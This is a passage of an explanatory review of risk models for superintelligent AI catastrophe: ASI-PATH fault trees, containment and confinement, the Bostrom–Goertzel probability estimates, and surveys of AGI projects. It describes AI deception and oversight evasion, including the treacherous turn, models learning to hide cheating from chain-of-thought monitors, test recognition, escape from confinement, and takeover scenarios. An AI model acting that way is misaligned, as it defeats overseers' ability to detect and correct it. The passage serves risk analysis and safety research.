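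The structure favors trying several approaches at once. Suppose each of the ten failures under one approach has an independent 10% chance of happening. Any one of them is enough to ruin the approach, so the approach fails 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the time. If people try all three approaches, and each fails independently at that rate, all three fail only about 28% of the time. A misunderstanding that affected all three would reduce the benefit.

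The gate between the two stages is also a problem because it is another OR. Read strictly, it means an approach fails if anything is missing at either stage, even if the work done before launch would have been enough. Barrett and Baum treat this question as unresolved in the other version of their goal-safety branch.

### The gates marked "AND/OR?"

The other version covers specific safety measures instead of general approaches. Four types of measure go into the seed AI before launch:

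- goals that will be safe once the AI is superintelligent;
- goal stability, so that they don't change along the way;
- openness to training during takeoff, which is close to what the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called corrigibility, or cooperating with attempts at correction;
- any other measure.

Another node covers measures people take during takeoff. The tree has no node for measures taken afterward, because Barrett and Baum assume that a superintelligence would be beyond human influence.

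They did not know whether safety would take one of these measures or all of them, so they labeled two gates "AND/OR?". Because a fault tree tracks failures, an AND gate is the optimistic case, where one good measure is enough, and an OR gate is the pessimistic case, where safety takes all of them.

One of the uncertain gates joins the four measures built in before launch. The other joins those measures, as a group, to the measures during takeoff. If all five nodes fail half the time, independently, the chance that goal safety fails depends almost entirely on the gates:

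| Measures before launch | The two stages | Goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough (AND) | Either stage is enough (AND) | 3% |
| It takes all four (OR) | Either stage is enough (AND) | 47% |
| Any one is enough (AND) | It takes both stages (OR) | 53% |
| It takes all four (OR) | It takes both stages (OR) | 97% |

With two AND gates, all five have to fail, and the chance is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. With two OR gates, any one failure is enough, so the chance is 31 in 32. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could give each combination of gates a probability. Giving all four the same weight produces an average of 50%, which hides the possibility that the real chance is 3% or 97%.

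The choice between AND and OR gates matters even when the safety measures are fairly reliable. If researchers cut each measure's failure rate from 50% to 10%, two OR gates would still give a 41% chance that goal safety fails. Five measures with a 50% failure rate would do far better under AND gates than five with a 10% failure rate under OR gates. The choice of gates would matter less if the measures tended to fail together.

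The correct structure may combine AND and OR. Barrett and Baum give two examples for the measures before launch. Safe goals may be useless if they aren't stable, which suggests that an AI needs both. But an AI that is open to training may need neither at launch, because people can adjust its goals later. Both examples could be right. If so, and leaving aside the catch-all, these measures would fail if the AI resists training AND its goals are either unsafe or unstable. With the same 50% failure rates, the chance of failure is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%. An analyst could easily add another gate to show this, but would first have to know that the structure was correct.

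The answer also affects which safety research to fund. If one measure is enough, it makes sense to fund the most promising, but if all of them are needed, the money should go to whichever one people are neglecting.

### Where people could intervene

Barrett and Baum add five interventions to the tree, using influence-diagram arrows to show which events each could make less likely. They take most of the interventions from a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy.

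| Intervention | What it would affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky AI research | Each route to a seed AI, and the creation of an ASI without containment | Could misjudge a project, or miss secret and foreign ones |
| Encouragement of safety research | All 30 goal-safety failures | Informal encouragement may carry little weight |
| Enhancement of human abilities | The three kinds of soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced humans could build dangerous AI themselves |
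| Confinement, or limits built into an AI on how it can affect the world | Escape by an ASI | Could fail against a very capable AI |
| Enforcement, in which AIs restrain other AIs | Escape by an ASI | The enforcing AIs must be willing and able to do it |

The review boards were modeled on the US government's oversight of biology experiments that could be misused, in which the Department of Health and Human Services decides what to fund and under what precautions. A board might be quite good at spotting a large, dedicated neuromorphic project but would be less useful against an AI that emerged from a network as widespread as the internet. A separate arrow therefore runs from the boards to each route, so that an analyst can give each arrow a different strength.

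Safety research also has separate arrows for before and after takeoff begins. Before takeoff, it might be fairly easy to persuade developers to at least attempt a mathematical proof. Once takeoff has begun, there may be no time to correct a bad theory about how to train the AI.

Barrett and Baum draw no arrow to any of the three kinds of hard takeoff. Their definition of confinement could in principle cover a seed AI, but they connect confinement only to escape by an ASI. They also draw no arrow to the conditions that the AI doesn't make its own goals safe and that nothing deters it. They say the selection is only illustrative, so the missing arrows don't mean that nothing would help. Still, the tree offers little guidance on what to do about a hard takeoff, except a reason to make the seed AI safe beforehand.

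Interventions can also raise the risk in another part of the tree. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, pointed out that strict confinement might keep an AI from learning what people value, which would make its goals less safe. The published tree has no arrow for this effect. Enforcement has a similar problem, because an AI trying to stop a dangerous AI might damage a safe one. The goal-safety branch includes AIs that interfere with other AIs among its possible adversaries.

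The companion chapter covers broader policies. Governments could give up ASI, but that would be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice its benefits. Security agencies could secretly sabotage dangerous projects, as they reportedly did to Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet computer virus. Barrett and Baum think this might gain some time, but could also provoke a public backlash, make the developers more determined and teach them to hide. They suggest that safety research could be more cost-effective than giving up ASI, because it is much cheaper.

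### What a model without numbers can do

Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain, and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. They regarded the published tree as version 1.0. According to Kumar, GCRI had a longer draft of about 100 pages in 2016 and hoped to turn it into a book. Baum's example of a detail to model was whether researchers could test an AI and recognize a dangerous design before losing control of it. The published tree has no separate node for that.

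In the meantime, they claimed that the tree could help people communicate about the risk, identify the main uncertainties, watch for early warning signs and think of ways to intervene. In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum cite a risk assessment textbook for the view that the structured thinking and discussion behind a model are often more useful than its results.

The "AND/OR?" gates support this. A writer can recommend safe goals, stable goals and openness to training in three separate paragraphs without considering whether one of them would be enough, but someone drawing a fault tree has to connect them with a gate. The containment mistake is also an example, in a way, because it is easy to find once the two safeguards need a gate.

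But the tree can't rank the five interventions. GCRI's nuclear model could compare precautions because it had numbers, though very rough ones. ASI-PATH can show a government that review boards and safety research act on different events, but not which to fund first.

The tree also depends on a small literature. The routes to a seed AI come largely from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the types of takeoff and most of the interventions from Sotala and Yampolskiy. Skeptics such as Bringsjord are cited mainly for their doubts about one of the six conditions. Most of the detail comes from people who already took the scenario seriously, so the tree probably lacks anything they all overlooked.

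There were few alternatives to ASI-PATH. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases for journal articles on the subject and found 16. Half were philosophical discussions. Only five used any kind of modeling, and two of those were ASI-PATH and the follow-up by Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy. The search excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where much of the discussion was taking place, but it shows how little formal modeling had reached the journals.

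### Whether superintelligence is like other technological risks

Barrett and Baum argue that analyzing the risk of a superintelligence catastrophe is not fundamentally different from analyzing the risk of other technological catastrophes, because both consist of events and conditions in which people interact with something they have built. They call this good news because it makes the work easier. They expected some readers to think that superintelligence was too new for established methods, and they concede that humans losing control to their own technology would be new.

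Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take nearly the opposite view, calling modern AI a "fundamentally different class of hazard". An engineer can assess a power grid by listing its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that, and an AI can also fail in ways that aren't on anyone's diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly object that analysts in nuclear power and aerospace can specify the possible failures in advance and set limits on them, but general-purpose AI operates in too many situations for that.

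The point about parts is only a minor problem for ASI-PATH, because the tree doesn't describe the inside of an AI. It has nodes for events such as developers making no attempt at goal safety, which an analyst can study without understanding a neural network. Adaptive opponents are not entirely new either, since analysts had already used fault trees for homeland security, where terrorists can look for a way around each safeguard. Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt probabilistic risk assessment for AI, not abandon it.

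The point about unforeseen failures is much more serious. Unlike a terrorist, an ASI is by definition smarter than the people trying to anticipate what it might do. Barrett and Baum account for the unforeseen with catch-all nodes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". These keep the tree logically complete, but someone eventually has to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has thought of. For nuclear reactors, the accident record gives some idea of how often the engineers' lists were incomplete. There is no such record for superintelligence, and the catch-all nodes could contain most of the risk.

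So the claim holds for drawing the fault tree, but it is too optimistic about filling the tree in. That is harder for superintelligence than for a reactor because there is no precedent and the opponent is intelligent.

### Takeovers the tree doesn't cover

ASI-PATH models a launch, then a takeoff, then a superintelligence, but the development of current AI is less orderly. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that further training and new releases can change how a system makes decisions, and that systems use tools and interact with one another. If people and AIs share the work of improving the next model, it may be hard to tell when a takeoff began, or whether a safety measure came before or during it. The soft-takeoff branch fits this situation best, but an analyst must still choose a starting point.

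Deliberate misuse of AI has only a small place in the tree, which includes people who interfere with an AI's goals or who build an ASI and leave it uncontained. Much current work is about more direct misuse. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with some kinds of loss of control. An attacker who used AI to help make a biological weapon could cause a global catastrophe without the AI gaining an advantage over anyone.

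The tree also has no way to combine the risks from repeated launches. Its scenario allows for more than one ASI, but Baum and colleagues left the effect on overall risk to future research. The effect could be large. If each launch had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, 20 launches would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. But the launches might well not be independent, because the first ASI could prevent all later ones, with good or bad results.

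The largest omission from ASI-PATH is an AI takeover without a takeoff. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024) distinguishes a rapid takeover by a single system from a gradual one by many. In the gradual takeover, people hand over more and more of the economy and infrastructure to connected AI systems because doing so is profitable. Eventually the systems can run without people, who can no longer provide for themselves. Baum traces this scenario mainly to writing by Paul Christiano in 2019 and Andrew Critch in 2021, after ASI-PATH came out.

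Other researchers have since developed similar ideas. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, the only kind ASI-PATH covers, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society without any single transformative advance in AI.

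Most of the six conditions don't apply to such a case. There may be no seed AI and no single system with decisive strategic advantage, so there would be no system to contain in ASI-PATH's sense. Each system might do just what its owner wanted and the combined result could still be a disaster, so making every AI's goals safe might not prevent it.

An analyst could add an OR gate near the top of the tree, with takeoff on one branch and gradual takeover on the other. Filling in the new branch would be harder, because human influence would decline by degrees and a fault tree works best with events that either happen or don't. Each company that automates would also put pressure on its competitors to do the same, and an ordinary fault tree can't represent that feedback loop. One workaround is to choose a threshold, such as the point where people can no longer remove the AI systems without wrecking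 the economy, and work down from there to its causes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual scenarios and notes that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a change in the law could interrupt it, which might give people time to regain some control. An extended tree would need a node for the failure of every such interruption, just as ASI-PATH has one for the failure of containment.

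## Putting probabilities on the fault tree

Barrett and Baum published ASI-PATH without numbers, but soon tried adding some. In December 2017, Baum and colleagues used the tree to work out what an argument between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel implied about the probability of catastrophe. Goertzel, who had helped Baum run the 2009 survey, had criticized Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* in articles in 2015 and 2016.

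Baum and colleagues thought both men's arguments were plausible, so they gave some weight to each instead of dismissing either side. Analysts of other risks had long handled disagreement this way, treating it as different estimates for the same part of a model. Baum and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for ASI.

### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about

One dispute was whether people could detect an AI's bad values while it was still weak enough to stop. Bostrom feared what he called a treacherous turn. At first the AI can do only simple, useful tasks, so its values hardly matter. As it becomes more intelligent, it realizes that people will reprogram it or shut it down if they learn what it wants, so it pretends to share their goals. Once it is strong enough, it takes over the world and pursues its real goals.

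Goertzel thought the AI would fail at the pretending stage, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". It would probably do something people disliked before it had learned that they disliked it or how to fake good behavior. Its developers would notice, because they would still be smarter than the AI and in control of it. Baum and colleagues named this idea the sordid stumble. They pointed out that detection also depends on human effort, since an AI that lies badly can still succeed if nobody is checking.

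The two men also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argued that it would be easier to build an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi than one with anything like human values. This supports the "difficulty thesis", that even careful designers who try to give an AI good goals may fail. Goertzel preferred the "weak difficulty thesis", which he took from Kaj Sotala. On this view, human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but AIs keep getting better at learning complicated things.

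Baum and colleagues added that the key question is whether good values are harder to achieve than world domination. Nearly all humans have tolerable values, while almost none could take over the world, and a single bodyguard could have killed even Genghis Khan. They concede that AI minds may differ from human ones. This is a big concession because AIs lack the biology and the long childhood among other humans that people share.

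The last dispute was over what happens if the designers fail. Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. He called this goal-content integrity. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as "Joy, Growth, and Choice", whatever they started with. He thought such universal values would probably be so abstract that they could fit many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent.

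### From arguments to probabilities

Each dispute corresponds to one of the six conditions in ASI-PATH. If people can spot bad values early, they are more likely to contain the AI. If values are easy to teach, human attempts at goal safety are more likely to succeed. If minds converge on good values, the AI may make its own goals safe. Baum and colleagues assumed a probability of 1 for the other three conditions.

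They then estimated each probability twice, once from each man's position, and chose how much weight to give each position. The formula multiplies three weighted averages:

P(catastrophe) = (W₃B × P₃B + W₃G × P₃G) × (W₄B × P₄B + W₄G × P₄G) × (W₅B × P₅B + W₅G × P₅G)

P is a probability and W is a weight. B and G stand for Bostrom and Goertzel, and the numbers identify the third, fourth and fifth conditions in the tree. The two weights for each condition add up to 1.

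| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 4. Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

These figures give four estimates of the risk:

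- **Bostrom's arguments alone:** 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51
- **Goertzel's arguments alone:** 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10
- **The authors' weights:** 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25
- **Equal weights:** 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26

The weights reflect what Baum and colleagues thought of the arguments. They strongly favored the sordid stumble, because the AIs of 2017 could recognize faces but were far from able to outwit people through elaborate deception. They leaned toward the weak difficulty thesis because a system that can learn faces might also learn values. But they sided with Bostrom on goal-content integrity. They saw no reason for all minds to converge on the same values, because an agent's values come mainly from how its mind is built and what it experiences.

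The comparison with face recognition is less convincing for values than it looks, because Bostrom's worry was about getting an AI to *care* about human values, and an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. The treacherous turn requires an AI that understands human values well enough to pretend to share them.

Baum and colleagues inferred these probabilities from the writing of Bostrom and Goertzel, neither of whom supplied any. They thank Goertzel, but not Bostrom, for comments on a draft. Either man might have rejected the number, 51% or 10%, that they inferred for him.

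Multiplying the probabilities also shows which disagreements matter most. Bostrom's total is about 5.1 times Goertzel's, the product of a factor of 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for human attempts at goal safety and 1.9 for the AI's own goals. The dispute over deception, which concerns containment, makes the least difference. Baum and colleagues deliberately kept that gap small because containment also depends on things like the speed of takeoff.

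### How much the 25% depends on its assumptions

Because three conditions are set to 1, the result is a conditional probability, roughly the chance of catastrophe if someone builds a seed AI that can become superintelligent and nothing deters it. Baum and colleagues thought two of these assumptions were close to the truth, but they considered the creation of a seed AI "by no means guaranteed". If its probability is 50%, the total probability of catastrophe falls to about 13%, and if it is 10%, to 2.5%. They also gave no deadline, which any figure for total risk needs because a seed AI is more likely to exist by 2100 than by 2030.

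They warned that 25% was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. They had put little effort into the estimates, and a single very small factor is enough to make a product tiny. The 25% figure could be too low by at most a factor of four, because a probability can't exceed 1. But they also wrote that both experts could be wrong and that other plausible positions could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

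The figure for equal weights depends on a further assumption. Averaging the two men's estimates for each condition separately treats the disputes as three independent coin tosses, so Bostrom might be right about deception and Goertzel about everything else. Suppose instead that one of them is right throughout, with even odds on which. The answer is then the average of the two totals:

(0.513 + 0.10) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.31.

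The risk has risen from 26% to 31%, even though the individual probabilities haven't changed, because the high estimates now occur together. The shared power line in the flooded cellar had the same effect. The true figure may be somewhere in between, since how closely AI minds will resemble human ones, for example, could affect more than one of the disputes. Linking the disputes makes much less difference with the paper's own weights, which strongly favor Goertzel on one question and Bostrom on another. Even the tightest possible link then raises the total only from 25% to 26%.

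A more serious problem is that the calculation counts value convergence only as a way for an AI to become safe after its designers fail. Baum and colleagues mention that an AI with good values might also drift toward bad ones if all minds converge, but they leave this out of the calculation. If convergence were complete, every AI would end up with the same values whether or not its designers succeeded. On the estimate used for Goertzel, those values have a 50% chance of being unsafe, so the total would be 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, instead of 10%. An analyst could count this drift as a failure of human goal safety, which includes keeping goals stable, but the 0.40 in the table is based only on how hard values are to teach.

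Even so, both men's arguments imply a high risk with these numbers. Baum and colleagues pointed out that a 10% chance of a major catastrophe could justify extensive regulation. They thought the details of the disagreement were more useful than the totals, and wanted later studies to formally survey more experts and test how the results changed with different inputs.

### Whether a flawed AI still gives itself away

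In 2017 a 90% weight on the sordid stumble was reasonable. Since then, researchers have been able to study systems that sometimes misbehave and sometimes hide it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers scan this text for signs of cheating or bad intentions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that this has worked well for detecting misbehavior but may be fragile if training methods change or models grow.

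Experiments at OpenAI have shown one way that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. Researchers trained models with a reward that depended partly on what a monitor found in that reasoning. A little of this pressure made the models more capable and better behaved, but under too much, they learned to hide their intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

This fits neither man's account very well. The models did stumble first, as Goertzel predicted, since a monitor could spot their cheating at the start. But training then rewarded them for not revealing the cheating, so they learned to hide it without any secret plan to wait until they were strong enough to take over. A stumble helps people only if their response fixes the behavior instead of hiding it.

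Anthropic has accidentally put this kind of pressure on its models more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents obscure how well current models are aligned. Developers might miss bad behavior, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Later models could also inherit the habit if developers train them on earlier models' reasoning. The post adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

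Models have also become better at recognizing tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 model, Argon, recognizes them much more often than its predecessors did, though it is unclear how much this changes its behavior. He quotes Google's safety report, in which the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching a level of stealth and awareness at which it might evade human oversight. He also quotes Argon on why it must not hijack a compiler: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon decided against the hijack, but it evidently knew what people would object to, whereas Goertzel had expected a flawed AI to expose itself before it knew that.

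Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose one model in ten has dangerous goals, and a test detects 80% of those models without ever flagging a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models learn to recognize the test and it detects only 20% of them, that chance is about 8%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test.

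Goertzel's argument that lying is difficult is still a good one. METR (2025) describes an experiment in which two older Gemini models had to solve hard science problems while making their written reasoning look as if it was about a different science. They could not fool a monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. Mowshowitz reports a similar loss for Argon, which can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, but does worse on hard tasks. The security incidents caused by AI agents in 2026 were also stumbles of a sort, because they exposed bad behavior well before any AI could take over.

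On balance, 90% now looks too high. AIs that are far from able to take over the world can already hide some misbehavior and recognize some tests, and in 2017 Baum and colleagues had expected plenty of warning before that happened. But none of this evidence shows a model keeping up a long deception about its basic goals, which is what the treacherous turn requires, so a probability closer to 50% seems reasonable.

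That change makes hardly any difference in the model. Giving the sordid stumble even odds raises the total from 25% to 27%, and dropping it altogether raises the total to 30%. The effect is small because deception affects only containment in the model, and only by ten percentage points. Hidden flaws would presumably also make it harder to teach an AI good values, because trainers wouldn't see what needed correcting. If successful deception raised the chance that human goal safety fails from 55% to 75%, the total would be about 41%. The new evidence therefore casts more doubt on the model's structure than on the 90% estimate.

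### Confining an AI or teaching it

Baum and colleagues applied the model to the practical question of how strictly to confine an AI. Confinement means preventing the AI from exchanging information with the outside world without permission. Developers might disconnect it from the internet and put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. These measures make containment more likely to succeed, but they could also cut the AI off from the people and examples it needs to learn human values.

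Bostrom favored strict confinement, and even suggested a single international project whose scientists would live in isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside. Goertzel wanted an open project. He and Joel Pitt argued that an AI would be less likely to go wrong if it interacted with many people as it developed.

The risk depends on the probability that containment fails multiplied by the probability that human goal safety fails. Suppose both are 50%. If confinement cuts the first to 40%, it lowers the overall risk only if the second stays below 62.5%, because 0.40 × 0.625 equals 0.50 × 0.50.

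The estimates in the table help explain why the two men gave opposite advice. On Bostrom's view, human goal safety already fails 90% of the time, so confinement can't make it much worse. Even if confinement made that failure certain, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of escape from 60% to below 54%. On Goertzel's view, goal safety fails only 40% of the time, so confinement could make it much worse. If confinement made that failure certain, it would have to cut the chance of escape from 50% to below 20% to be worthwhile.

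Baum and colleagues did not estimate how strongly confinement affects either probability, so they recommended no particular level. They did suggest working around the problem by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the enclosure. Modern language models are trained in a fairly similar way, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone gives them access to the internet. A model can learn about human values this way while confined, but it may not adopt them.

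### How to get better estimates

In their 2017 chapter on managing ASI research, Barrett and Baum explain how an analyst could improve on rough guesses like these. For timing, they suggest event trees, which start from a present condition and branch forward into possible outcomes. One example has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100, each with a probability that a decisive breakthrough in AI occurs that year. They distinguish such sudden insights from "grind", meaning steady progress with known techniques, such as making faster chips. An analyst might forecast grind by extending a trend, but that wouldn't work for a breakthrough.

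They also recommend dividing the work between two groups. AI researchers know which steps might lead to ASI, so they should help structure the model. Specialists in technological forecasting can better estimate how long such steps usually take. The model should include intermediate steps that people can check, so that it doesn't depend on expert opinion alone for decades.

Experts who give probabilities should also indicate how confident they are in them. One standard method treats each opinion as if it came from a number of past trials. For example, one expert's view of containment might be worth 6 failures in 10 trials, and a more confident expert's 50 in 100. Adding them gives 56 in 110, or about 51%, and the second expert has more influence because that opinion counts as more trials. An analyst can also multiply each expert's trials by a weight. In the Bostrom-Goertzel model, every estimate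 is a single number, so a reader can't tell whether 0.60 means "close to 0.60" or "I have no idea".

Barrett and Baum warn against combining opinions automatically. When experts start from different assumptions, an average can hide what matters most about their disagreement. Bostrom and Goertzel start from different assumptions, which is a good reason to report 51% and 10% alongside the 25%.

An analyst can also calculate how much settling a dispute would reduce the risk. Suppose strict confinement leaves a 20% risk of catastrophe if Bostrom is right and 30% if Goertzel is, while an open project leaves 40% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, both options have an average risk of 25%. If researchers could find out who was right before anyone had to choose, people would pick confinement if it was Bostrom and openness if it was Goertzel, cutting the average risk by ten percentage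 points, to 15%. This reduction is an upper limit, because real research leaves some uncertainty. If confinement were safer whoever was right, the research would not change the decision.

Most decision analysis also requires a value for the outcome. Barrett and Baum cite published estimates of the value of preventing human extinction that range from $600 trillion to infinity. Their cost-effectiveness approach avoids choosing one. They also advise analysts not to publish information that is hard to find elsewhere and would help someone malicious or careless, since research on ASI risk could itself increase the risk.

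### Counting the projects that might build AGI

GCRI also collected data on the people who might build a seed AI. Research on AGI risk had mostly been theoretical and had little to do with actual projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every active AGI project and found 45. A follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

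The number of projects matters partly because teams racing to be first each have a reason to skimp on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a game-theory analysis by Stuart Armstrong and others, in which the danger rises with the number of teams, how strongly each prefers its own AGI to its rivals', and how evenly matched they are. The surveys provide some evidence on all three factors, using the projects' stated goals and sizes.

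Baum searched technical surveys, the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, online lists and the web. He recorded each project's type of institution, country, size and goals, whether it shared its code, whether it had military connections and what it was doing about safety. In 2020 the team also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and used suggestions from readers. A project counted as active if there was any visible sign of work on it in the previous three years.

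Almost all of the 60% increase, from 45 projects to 72, came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the team found one more that was active then but had since stopped. Adding those 25 to the original 45 gives at least 70 projects in 2017, so the real increase was about 3%.

| | 2017, as first surveyed | 2017, recounted in 2020 | 2020 |
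|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| With code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| With known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| With humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| With the goal of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Actively working on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |

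In the first survey, academic projects outnumbered those at private companies by almost two to one. But the original search had missed many small firms, and the recount put private companies ahead even in 2017.

A quarter of the projects in the 2020 survey were working on safety. Another 12 acknowledged the issue, four dismissed it, and 38 had no position that the team could find, though some may have worked on safety privately. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary describes three main clusters. Some companies said they wanted to benefit humanity and worked on safety, academic groups mostly wanted to advance knowledge and did not work on safety, and many small companies with varied goals did no safety work either.

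Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a dangerous race might be avoidable. Nearly half the projects were based in the United States, most of the rest were in allied countries, and five were in China. Many projects shared staff or collaborated. The US took part in six of the nine projects with any Chinese involvement, which looked more like cooperation than rivalry. Military connections mostly involved basic research, and the team found no public sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, though it could not rule out secret programs.

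The team was warier about stated goals. Forty-five projects were at for-profit companies, but only three named profit as a goal. The team worried that if work on AGI started to make money in the short term, companies would do more of it and resist regulation harder. In 2020 they saw only hints of such short-term profit, but making money from AGI work has since become the normal business of the largest AI companies.

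The surveys' biggest limitation was their treatment of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one, so the team included only those with a stated goal of building AGI. They could easily miss people who were making progress toward AGI under another name. They also checked seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, and found no AGI projects there. They classed Google Brain, a Google research group, as mainly narrow AI, although the transformer had come largely from that group.

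The count of 72 gives every project equal weight, but the smallest were one person's hobby and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. The team rated only four as large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Switzerland. DeepMind and OpenAI went on to be among the leaders in AI, while Anthropic did not yet exist. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that a few big projects might account for most of the progress and that policymakers might do best to concentrate on them, advice that has aged better than the total count.

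## Pathway models from other small groups, 2015 to 2022

GCRI was one of several small groups trying to map how AI might cause a catastrophe. Between 2015 and 2022, others listed the dangers, sorted them into types and linked them into models. Their most important disagreement was over whether a catastrophe would require every condition in a chain to hold, or whether any one of many separate routes could lead to it.

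Suppose five things could go wrong, each with an independent 10% chance. If a catastrophe requires all five, its probability is one in 100,000. If any one is enough, the probability is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

An analyst could get every individual probability right and still be wrong about the total by a factor of 41,000.

### Lists of responses and dangers

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of proposed responses to AGI risk was the source of most of ASI-PATH's interventions. It covered actions by society, such as regulating research; external limits on an AI, such as confinement; and ways to design an AI whose goals would not lead it to do harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought external limits might help with early AGIs but would probably fail against much smarter ones. For the long run, they saw most promise in human-like designs and in value learning, where an AI learns what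 people want. Barrett and Baum attached the responses to a fault tree to work out which sequence of events each would interrupt, which the survey had not done.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, then made a matching list of dangers, sorted by when an AI becomes dangerous and why. The paper came out formally in 2016. Its grid has eight cells, with examples like these:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
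|---|---|---|
| Someone's intention | A military builds robot soldiers, or a criminal writes software to commit crimes | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI, which then tries to cause as much cancer as possible |
| A mistake | Designers choose a goal that conflicts with human values | An AI misunderstands a command, or obeys a foolish one |
| The environment | People run an AI that they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps an AI friendly |
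| The AI itself | A self-improving AI develops its own goals | An AI behaves well for years, then takes over |

The grid lists causes as different as cosmic rays and design mistakes without giving their probabilities, but Yampolskiy did rank the causes by danger. Most safety researchers were working on the risks of poor design, and he thought they should worry more about people who make an AI malevolent on purpose. Such an AI would be the hardest to defend against, because its designer could include every other kind of flaw. He thought very little could prevent this until the law made it a crime. He also saw that it would be hard to distinguish a malevolent AI from a better military weapon.

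His argument addresses how bad such an AI would be, but not how likely anyone is to build one. Accidents may be more likely, since few people want to destroy humanity and every designer makes mistakes. Still, the taxonomy covers deliberate misuse, which ASI-PATH mostly leaves out. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects published accounts of AI risks, later used the taxonomy as the starting point for sorting them by cause.

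In *Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence* (*AI & Society*, 2020), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger instead sorted catastrophes by the AI's level of capability, arguing that different disasters dominate at each level. An AI might cause a catastrophe before it can improve itself, for example as a weapon; during takeoff, while escaping from confinement; or once it controls the world, by pursuing hostile or subtly flawed goals or by breaking down. They found several dozen scenarios and concluded that no single solution would cover them, so each level of AI needs its own safety measures. ASI-PATH, by contrast, covers only catastrophes that occur once an ASI exists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites both this classification and Yampolskiy's.

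These models were not independent. Yampolskiy thanked Baum, Barrett and Turchin for comments on his draft, and Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute helped pay for both his taxonomy and ASI-PATH. When the models agree, it may be because the same few people were reading one another's work.

### Sotala's case for many routes

Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argued that each part of an AI catastrophe could come about in several ways. In logic, "disjunctive" describes alternatives joined by "or". Sotala was replying to skeptics, who often said that such a catastrophe would require a long list of assumptions to hold. He wrote the chapter at the Foundational Research Institute, a small group that studied how to prevent extreme suffering.

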